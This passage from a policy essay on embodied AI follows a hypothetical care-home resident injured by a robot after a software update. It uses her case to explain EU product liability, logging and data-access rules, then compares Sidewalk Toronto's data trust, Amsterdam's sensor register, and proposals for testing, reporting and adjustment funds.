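The third looks the most promising for Keller. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and a lifting robot that drops someone is fairly similar. The maker might reply that Keller suddenly twisted out of the robot's arms. If the sensor data could not show whether she did, she could fall back on the fourth, which would not require her to explain how the AI works or why its workings make her case difficult.

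If the court accepts that the robot was defective and the injury is typical of that kind of defect, it presumes that the defect caused the injury. A broken hip is a typical result of a robot letting go too early. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, so Keller could still lose.

### The maker's defenses

Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they supplied the product. The manufacturer cannot use this defense here because its own update introduced the defect.

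The manufacturer could argue that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the robot was under its control. That would be difficult if the defect were a shorter grip check, because a test with a moving dummy might easily have exposed it. Finland excludes this defense, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

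The maker also could not reduce Keller's compensation by blaming Jonas for pressing the button too late. If a defect and a third party's mistake both contribute to an injury, the maker is still liable to the injured person for all the harm. This is almost the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone. The maker might try to recover some of the money from the care home under national law, and a court could reduce the award if Keller herself had been negligent.

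A contract also cannot limit what the company owes an injured person, so a cap like the one in 1X's pre-order terms would not apply to Keller's claim.

If the maker restored the three-second pause the day after the fall, that update alone would not prove that the old version was defective. Without this protection, companies would have a reason to delay safety fixes, though Keller might find the rule unfair.

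### The same fall under the old directive

If the care home had received the same robot in November 2026, the 1985 Product Liability Directive would normally apply, even though the fall happened in January 2027, because the date the company supplied the robot determines which directive applies. DLA Piper's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the old and new directives will operate side by side for about ten years.

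The comparison below draws on the new directive and on Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

| Issue | Robot supplied in November | Robot supplied in mid-December |
|---|---|---|
| Defect from a later update | Maker can argue that the robot was safe when supplied | Maker is liable while it controls updates |
| Suing the model developer | Unclear whether software alone is a product | Software is a product |
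| Getting the maker's evidence | Depends on national procedure | Court can order disclosure |
| Complex technical proof | Depends on national law | Court can presume a defect or its cause |
| Damaged belongings | Compensation subject to a €500 threshold | No threshold |
| Psychological injury | Not expressly included | Included if medically recognized |

The first row is the most important. The maker could truthfully argue that the robot was safe in November and became defective only in January.

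Keller would still have other options. German courts have long required manufacturers to monitor products after sale, and in negligence cases they often make the manufacturer prove that it was not at fault. They have also tended to make care homes explain falls that happen while staff are moving a resident. Under the old rules, her easiest claim might therefore be against the home, even though it did not write the update and might not have known about it. The new directive makes it easier to claim from the company that wrote the update.

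The update might bring the November robot under the new rules, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as newly supplied on the date of the change. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that older products may become covered this way. Unless other safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it increases the risk and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee. Keller would say that a faster lift meets both conditions, while the maker would say that it had always planned to adjust the timing.

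That second condition could encourage makers to write risk assessments broad enough to cover almost any update. Unless courts interpret the condition strictly, many robots already in use will stay under the 1985 rules however much their software changes.

### Which countries are ready

The original text of Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covered products supplied after December 9, 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to after December 8, so the new rules also cover a robot supplied on December 9.

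EU countries also had to turn the directive into national law by the same day. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, according to Reed Smith. Germany published its law on October 27, and Latvia's parliament passed one two days later, according to the Saeima's *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on January 1, 2027, more than three weeks late, according to the Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

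Other countries were further behind. Ireland had published no draft by December 4, although its government said it would meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Reed Smith had found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain by late summer.

If Keller lived in a country that missed the deadline, she could not rely on the directive against a private company. A judge would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but could not ignore a national rule that contradicts it. She might be able to sue the government for its delay, but that would be a heavy burden for someone with a broken hip.

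National versions will also differ slightly. The Finnish and Swedish drafts dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on claimants who have difficulty proving a defect. The change would help people like Keller, but the directive does not clearly allow it.

### Logs, human oversight and access to data

Liability law works much better if the robot has recorded what it did. Several other EU laws require records or give people access to them, but these laws take effect at different times. Liu gives the postponed dates for the AI Act and the start date of the Machinery Regulation, and Legal 500's *EU Legislation Roundup* (2026) describes the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty.

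| Duty | Law | Start | Covers Keller's robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give users the data their product generates | Data Act | September 12, 2025 | Yes |
| Report security flaws that attackers are exploiting | Cyber Resilience Act | September 11, 2026 | Yes |
| Keep records of safety decisions and software changes | Machinery Regulation | January 20, 2027 | No, the maker supplied it earlier |
| Logs, human oversight and duties on users of high-risk AI in regulated products | AI Act | August 2, 2028, postponed from August 2027 | No |

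Some of the AI Act already applies, including its ban on AI that exploits people's age or disability to distort their behavior in harmful ways. But the high-risk rules matter most to Keller. They can cover a robot if its AI performs a safety function and EU product law requires an outside body to check it before sale. A high-risk system must record events automatically, and its provider must design it so that people can oversee and stop it.

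An organization that uses a high-risk system, such as the care home, must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls. It must also assign oversight to people with the training, competence and authority to do it. The oversight requirement could protect Jonas if the home took it seriously, because he could refuse to use a robot that was moving too fast. But it would make him easier to blame if the home merely wrote his name on a form.

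The 2026 amendments postponed these duties by a year for AI in regulated products, and until December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as hiring. Companies had a fair reason to want more time, because the technical standards were late, but the delay also weakens the Product Liability Directive. Under the directive, a court should presume that a robot is defective if it lacks logging equipment that the law requires. In January 2027 the AI Act did not yet require this equipment, so Keller could not use its absence to trigger the presumption.

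The Machinery Regulation comes closer to helping Keller. It requires a robot to collect evidence of changes to its safety software, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. If the care home had received its robot after January 20, the maker would have had to keep a trace of the update for five years. The records are meant for safety regulators, so Keller might still need a court order to see them. Germany's rule on disclosure by authorities could help her here.

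The Data Act lets the user of a connected product get its data free of charge from the company that holds it, and pass it to someone else. The user is whoever owns, rents or leases the product, which here means the care home. The home could request the robot's sensor readings and give them to Keller's lawyer, though it might hesitate if they also showed its own mistakes. The right covers raw and lightly processed data, but not the conclusions the maker's software drew from them. Keller has a separate right under data protection law to get personal data about herself, which could include video of the fall.

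### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Keller might also sue the care home, for example if it had skipped the staff training the maker recommended. The Product Liability Directive does not cover this claim because the home neither made nor supplied the robot, so she would have to prove fault under national law.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims of this kind. It would have let courts order both the providers of high-risk AI and the organizations using it to disclose information about it. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty and that the AI's output had caused the harm, the court could have presumed that the breach influenced the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

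Opponents of the proposal argued that the new Product Liability Directive already covered most injuries to consumers, and that more rules on top of the AI Act would create costs and confusion. The draft also left each country to define fault, so it would not have produced a single European standard. Keller's case partly supports the opponents, because German courts already help people who fall during an assisted lift, and the proposal would have added little to her claim against the home.

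Supporters of the proposed AI Liability Directive, including Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the European Parliament's work on it, argued that withdrawing it would leave victims to rely on differing national laws. Their argument is strongest when nobody is physically injured. Suppose the robot's software always made residents with foreign accents wait until last. The Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination alone, and a resident suing the home would have to show how an opaque program made its choices. The AI Liability Directive would have made that easier.

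A third view was that the proposal was too weak to be worth saving. In a 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini favored making one clearly identified operator of a high-risk system strictly liable, much as Britain plans to do with self-driving cars. Strict liability would have helped Keller more than a presumption about fault. But it would make a small care home liable for harm caused by software it cannot change, unless the rule let the home recover the damages from the maker.

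### What liability leaves out

The robot has cameras in residents' bedrooms. If the maker kept the recordings and used them to train its next model, Keller would have no claim under the Product Liability Directive, because a privacy violation alone does not count as damage. She could complain to a data protection authority, which can impose large fines, or claim compensation under data protection law. But she would first have to find out what the maker had done, and there would be no physical injury to prompt an investigation.

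The directive also does nothing about the maker's power over the care home. If the maker doubled the subscription price after the home had cut its night staff, the home could not claim under the directive, because its loss would be purely economic and it is not a natural person. The Data Act would help the home take its data to a competitor. Competition law might also help if the maker dominated the market, as it helped American farmers against Deere, but neither law would bring back the staff quickly.

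Small harms to many people are difficult to address for a different reason. If the faster lifts left 20,000 residents across Europe with minor bruises, each could claim in theory, but few would go to court. EU countries must now allow collective lawsuits on behalf of consumers, which makes such claims more realistic. These lawsuits would still not cover care assistants who had to work faster to keep up with the robot. Liu's review of existing laws found that neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation would make such changes in people's work visible across the economy.

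Finally, the rules rarely hold the person who decided to shorten the pause accountable. Liability without fault helps Keller because she doesn't have to identify that person, but the court doesn't have to either. A judge might even refuse to order disclosure of who approved the update, since Keller can prove a defect without it. American jurors in the Tesla case at least had to judge the company's conduct before awarding punitive damages.

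The directive may indirectly improve companies' records. Matheson advises makers of connected medical products to establish who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides when to fix it. A company that followed this advice would have a list of the people in these roles, even if no court in a compensation case asked for it.

A prosecutor who took up Keller's injury would have to identify a person whose negligence caused it, because German criminal law punishes people and not companies. The engineer who wrote the update, the tester who passed it and the manager who wanted faster lifts could each blame the others. Jonas would probably be easier to single out, because he was the only one of the four in the room and everyone knows when he pressed the button.

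## Sidewalk Toronto and public-interest requirements for embodied AI

EU law lets Marta Keller seek compensation after the robot drops her, but she had no say in whether the care home leased it or what its maker could do with the recordings. Toronto had a chance to settle such questions in advance, because from 2017 to 2020 a public agency there negotiated with a technology company over sensors and automated streets before anyone had built them.

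### What Sidewalk Labs wanted to build

Waterfront Toronto is a corporation that the governments of Canada, Ontario and Toronto created to redevelop the lakeshore. In October 2017 it chose Sidewalk Labs, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, as its partner for Quayside, a 12-acre site. Leaders from all three levels of government celebrated the launch, according to The Logic's *Sidewalk Labs and Waterfront Toronto reach tentative deal on smart city development*.

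Sidewalk Labs planned streets that would sense conditions and act on them. Bike lanes would heat up before a snowstorm, and awnings would extend before rain. Waterfront Toronto's *Digital Governance Breakout Session Worksheet*, a handout for public consultation, lists traffic signals that would hold the walk sign for slow pedestrians and pavement sensors that would direct cars to empty curb space. License-plate readers would report double-parked cars to enforcement agencies.

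Sidewalk Labs' *Digital Innovation Appendix* (2019) listed 18 digital services with 52 subsystems. The company expected to buy about three-quarters of them from other firms and build the rest. It promised not to sell the data or use it for advertising.

In its June 2019 plan, Sidewalk Labs also asked for a 190-acre innovation district that reached far beyond Quayside, the role of lead developer at Quayside, new public bodies to run the district, and a government commitment to extend a light-rail line.

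### The data trust

A data trust is a legal structure in which an independent party manages data and decides who may use it. Sidewalk Labs proposed an "Urban Data Trust" for information that sensors gather in streets, publicly accessible spaces and some private buildings. Sidewalk Labs' own services would also have needed the trust's approval.

Sidewalk Labs' *Digital Innovation* sets out the procedure in four steps. A company that wanted to count cyclists with a camera, for example, would first classify the data, checking whether the camera captured personal information. It would then submit an assessment of the purpose, risks and safeguards, and the trust would decide whether the benefits outweighed the risks. If the trust approved, the company would register the camera, accept audits and sign a contract. The trust could sue over a breach, and the contract might let it enter the property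 and remove the camera.

The trust would have a five-member board overseeing a chief data officer, and fees from data collectors would pay for the staff. The board would include an expert in data governance, privacy or intellectual property, along with representatives of the community, the public sector, universities and Canadian business. Sidewalk Labs suggested that the trust could later become a public agency.

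The proposed data trust would have given Toronto more control over sensors than most cities have today, but National Magazine's *Designing data trusts* describes it as a trust in name only. It would have been a non-profit with authority over everyone inside a geographic boundary, and people would supposedly have consented to monitoring by walking past a sign. Sidewalk Labs admitted that it did not mean a legal trust, because legal trusts are not designed to benefit the general public.

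In *Sidewalk Labs' Proposal* (2019), the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario praised the aim of going beyond existing law but called the trust "problematic". He warned that the trust might approve a project that his office later found illegal. The city, which has elected leaders and legal duties, would need a non-profit's permission to collect data. In the trust's first phase, nobody independent would review its decisions, and residents might be unable to challenge them because they would not be parties to the contracts.

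The commissioner also noticed a large gap in the trust's coverage, which excluded data that people provide directly, for example through an app. Sidewalk Labs had proposed an app for planning and paying for trips, which could have recorded nearly everywhere a user went in the area. The trust would probably not have examined this app, although it would have examined a camera that counted cyclists. The commissioner wanted the province to write new privacy laws instead of relying on a company to design the solution.

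### What residents objected to

Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner, resigned as an adviser to Sidewalk Labs in October 2018 after learning that it could not force other companies to remove identifying details from data as they collected it. Two months later, Ontario's auditor general found that Waterfront Toronto's board had one weekend to consider its original agreement with Sidewalk Labs.

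In February 2019 the *Toronto Star* reported that Sidewalk Labs hoped for a share of future property taxes in return for financing infrastructure. Residents then formed #BlockSidewalk. In March the Canadian Civil Liberties Association wrote to the prime minister, the premier and the mayor, asking them to start over (Bryant 2019, *Open Letter from CCLA*). The association sued the following month.

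Other critics focused on consent. The Centre for Free Expression's *Google's "Urban Data" Plan* (2019) warned that landlords could put sensors in apartments and satisfy the transparency rules with an icon on the kitchen wall. It acknowledged that existing privacy laws would give tenants some protection. The objection still matters because tenants who understand the icon may have to accept the sensors if they have nowhere else to live.

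### What the agency accepted and refused

On the day the plan came out, Stephen Diamond published his objections in *Open Letter from Waterfront Toronto Board Chair, Stephen Diamond regarding Quayside*. He liked the plan's environmental and economic ideas but rejected the larger district and the company's role as lead developer. He also wanted proof that the data proposals complied with the law.

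He had a strong position because the planning agreement would end on October 31, 2019, unless Sidewalk Labs resolved these issues to the board's satisfaction. The main terms below come from Waterfront Toronto's *Plan Development Agreement Threshold Issues* (2019) and *Overview of Realignment of MIDP Threshold Issue Resolution*.

| Issue | Sidewalk Labs' proposal | Terms in October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
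| Area | 190 acres | 12 acres, with any expansion needing new approvals |
| Developer | Sidewalk Labs leads | Public competition to choose its partners |
| Data | Urban Data Trust | Waterfront Toronto leads, under existing law |
| Location of personal data | Trust sets rules for storage abroad | Canada |
| Patents | No claims over its Canadian digital patents | Canadian innovators can also use its foreign ones |
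| Public share of earnings | 10% of profits on technology tested there, for ten years | Share of worldwide net revenue, rate undecided |

Sidewalk Labs also agreed not to lobby governments on the project's privacy rules without the agency's consent, and not to make the project depend on new privacy laws. The agency would receive market value for the land, which appraisers put at about C$590 million. The change from profit to revenue mattered because a company can reduce its reported profit by shifting costs, though the agreement still allowed deductions.

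Diamond said Sidewalk Labs found it hard to move but "recognized that they had to move if they wanted to pursue a project", according to The Logic's *Breaking down the deal between Sidewalk Labs and Waterfront Toronto*. He told iNFOnews that the company had conceded the most important issues.

The agency could get these terms because Sidewalk Labs needed land that Waterfront Toronto and the city controlled, and the company had not yet installed anything residents relied on. If the talks failed, the agency would lose a partner but keep the site. Public opposition probably helped too, by making it politically safer to walk away. Plymouth's council had far less leverage over Flock, whose cameras were already on the town's poles, and Ruter had to build its own protections around buses it had bought.

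However, most of these gains never took effect. The patent pledge and the C$20 million that Sidewalk Labs promised for an institute and a venture fund depended on final agreements that were never signed. Sidewalk Labs did give the agency a permanent license to use the intellectual property it had created specifically for the site, whether or not the project went ahead. That is a modest result from two and a half years of work, but the clause was a sensible precaution that other cities could copy.

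### Why the project ended

By February 2020 Waterfront Toronto supported 144 of Sidewalk Labs' proposals, and its board was due to take a final vote that spring. Sidewalk Labs withdrew on May 7, before the vote. Its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, blamed economic uncertainty during the pandemic. He wrote that the company could not make the 12-acre project financially viable without giving up core parts of the plan.

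Opponents credited the public campaign. Another explanation is that the October terms had already ruined the business case, and Sidewalk Labs' own plan supports this. In it, the company predicted that its internet network could pay for itself only over a larger area, and that manufacturers would not redesign their devices to fit a new kind of street mount if only a few such mounts existed.

These explanations are compatible. The company continued for six months after accepting the smaller site, so losing the 190 acres cannot by itself explain the timing of its withdrawal, but the loss left the project vulnerable to further setbacks. Residents' opposition mattered mainly because it strengthened the agency's bargaining position in October. There is little sign that the agency was about to reject the plan.

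In *Statement from Waterfront Toronto Board Chair, Stephen Diamond* (2020), Diamond said Waterfront Toronto would still build a "next-generation community" at Quayside. In 2022 the agency chose two conventional property developers.

### Amsterdam's sensor register

Amsterdam took a simpler approach, and since December 2021 has required companies, research institutions and public bodies to report the sensors they place in public space. The city's online map shows each sensor's type and location, who is responsible for it and whether it processes personal data. If an owner fails to report a sensor, the city can have it removed at the owner's expense. Private individuals do not have to report their doorbell cameras.

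A resident who sees a box on a lamppost can look it up in the register and contact its owner. Under EU data protection law, the resident can then ask what personal data the owner holds, object to its use or complain to the regulator. The register does not let the resident veto the sensor. The trust would have weighed benefits against risks before an owner installed a sensor, but the city does not have to.

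The two ideas could work together. Smart Cities Dive reported that an early version of the Toronto trust would also have disclosed every data-collecting device. In the United States, volunteers have to map Flock's cameras by hand, so even a bare list would be progress. But a register depends on owners reporting honestly, and it suits sensors that stay in one place. A mapped location is little help to someone filmed by a passing delivery robot. A visible identification number linked to the register would be more useful for robots.

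### Testing and clearer liability

Sidewalk Labs needed land, so a city could bargain with it. Most robot makers don't need public land, and no single customer has comparable leverage over them, so the terms for embodied AI in general would have to come from legislation. Perlo and colleagues propose three sets of measures and Liu proposes four. Neither paper estimates what the measures would cost.

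| Proposal | Who would have to act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and certification (Perlo) | Legislatures, plus a public laboratory or approved private testers | Tests and delays before sale |
| Clearer liability (Perlo) | Legislatures and courts | Insurance, and products that makers decide not to sell |
| Safety nets and targeted taxes (Perlo) | Finance and labor ministries | Public spending, possibly slower adoption |
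| Deployment reporting (Liu) | Large users, integrators and platform operators | Data collection and audits |
| Accountability at each layer (Liu) | Regulators and every firm in the supply chain | Tracking versions and settings |
| Measured triggers (Liu) | Labor and competition authorities | Reviews, retraining and false alarms |
| Adjustment funds (Liu) | Governments and employers | Contributions from firms that automate |

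Perlo and colleagues want embodied AI to pass safety evaluations before the public uses it. Each system would come with a "model card" describing its training data, test results and intended settings, and the law could forbid using it in other settings. More dangerous systems would face stricter requirements, so a robot toy would face lighter tests than a driverless limousine. They also want industry standards to require a "black box" that records sensor input in the minutes before an accident, though they acknowledge that these recordings would be another target for hackers.

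Uber's fatal crash in Tempe is good evidence for checks before deployment, but it's harder to know what to test. Few reliable benchmarks for embodied AI exist, and Perlo and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect today's consumer-safety laboratories to evaluate these machines. Certification also covers a machine only as it was when tested. Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after a software fix, so a certificate would need to cover significant updates too. Safety tests also don't prevent misuse, since an officer could still use a license-plate reader that passed every test to track an ex-girlfriend.

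On liability, they recommend defining a responsible entity for each system, as Britain does for self-driving cars. They also say lawmakers should decide when a manufacturer is at fault for inadequate training or for withholding a safety update. They criticize holding only the "keeper" of a machine liable, a rule Germany applies to highly automated cars, because it leaves out the manufacturer and the software supplier. They suggest governments could prohibit robots wherever a person affected by a decision could not reach a human to reconsider it.

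The EU's new product liability rules already meet part of this demand, and they cover updates. Their main drawback could be that manufacturers hold back useful robots if they cannot predict how courts will rule, as Perlo and colleagues warn. Liability would also not reduce a supplier's control over its customers, and it rarely falls on the person who made the decision.

The economic proposals are the least developed. They include assistance for people who lose work to robots, a basic income, guaranteed access to AI systems, and taxes aimed at concentrated power. Perlo and colleagues call the existing ideas "sparse and abstract" and admit that someone must decide how workers would prove that a robot took their job. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates support the concern about jobs but do not show that any of these remedies would work. Payments would protect workers' income but would not restore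 their power to strike.

### Reporting, triggers and adjustment funds

Liu notes that governments count robots but don't measure how they affect work. Under Liu's proposal, large companies in heavily affected industries would regularly report each system's model version, supplier, location and operating hours, the tasks it affects, and changes in staffing. Authorities would publish totals and protect individual workers' data.

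Reporting would help settle arguments like the one over Amazon's robots and injuries, but by itself it would not hold anyone accountable for the results. Liu also expects companies to game the figures and recommends third-party audits.

His second proposal would give each firm duties that match what it controls. A model supplier would disclose its model's limits, a platform operator would let competing products connect, and all of them would report incidents. Regulators would need a record linking the model version, the integrator's settings and the outcome. Liu points to partial precedents, such as the lists of components that some software makers provide. In the hypothetical sidewalk collision, the earlier complaints could have reached the maker that had doubled the robot's reversing speed. But the proposal would assign duties to firms, not to the people inside them. It would also be hard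 to enforce against a foreign supplier. Liu would make market access depend on meeting the duties, but Ukraine, for example, could hardly threaten to expel Starlink.

Under the third proposal, changes in the reported figures would trigger a review. In Liu's warehouse example, a review begins if robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. For instance, a review would begin if robot hours rose from 100,000 to 125,000 (25%) and picking hours fell from 400,000 to 350,000 (12.5%). It could lead to advance notice for workers, retraining that the firm helps pay for, or targeted labor protections. A review could also begin if one platform controlled more than half of a region's automated warehouse capacity, in which case competition authorities might step in.

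Liu says these thresholds are illustrative and nobody has validated them. The first would miss some of what happened at Amazon. If the warehouse doubled its orders but kept picking hours at 400,000, each picker would have to work much faster, but this would not set off the trigger. The first threshold would also miss a company that avoided new hiring as it grew, as Amazon's robotics team reportedly planned to do. Adding a measure of items per hour would fix the first problem, and comparing hiring with sales would help with the second.

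Finally, automatic funds would pay for wage insurance, retraining and support for local economies, using contributions from employers or charges linked to deployment. Liu wants them to be automatic because existing programs often wait until someone formally loses a job, by which time wages and hours may have been falling for years. He accepts that a high charge could discourage useful robots. No such fund has been tested for embodied AI, and it would not change the owner's control over the machines.

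### Whether heavy rules would favor large firms

These requirements could strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain. Suppose certifying one robot design costs $2 million. A company selling 10,000 robots would pay $200 per robot, while one selling 100 would pay $20,000, the full price of a NEO. Large firms can also afford lawyers and seats on standards committees.

Some evidence of this effect comes from privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used around the time the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The overall change had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted among advertising suppliers.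 Robots are a different market, but the same mechanism could easily apply to them.

Liu responds by proposing to scale compliance costs with the size of the deployment, the industry's exposure and the risk, so that governments don't treat a small experiment like a national rollout. That works well for reporting and adjustment funds, because ten robots in one warehouse will not change a region's wages. It works less well for safety testing, because a small firm's robot can injure a patient as badly as a large firm's can. The government could better address this by paying for part of the testing, perhaps through the national laboratory that Perlo and colleagues suggest.

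Perlo and colleagues also accept that markets may sometimes reward safety without regulation, as Apple has made privacy a selling point. They doubt this will be enough, because companies racing to sell robots will have strong reasons to cut corners on safety.

The objection is weakest against rules that make large firms open up their systems. The order that makes Deere share its repair tools costs a small competitor nothing. Liu's interoperability duties would work similarly. A government worried about concentration should start with these rules and add expensive testing only where a machine can seriously hurt someone.
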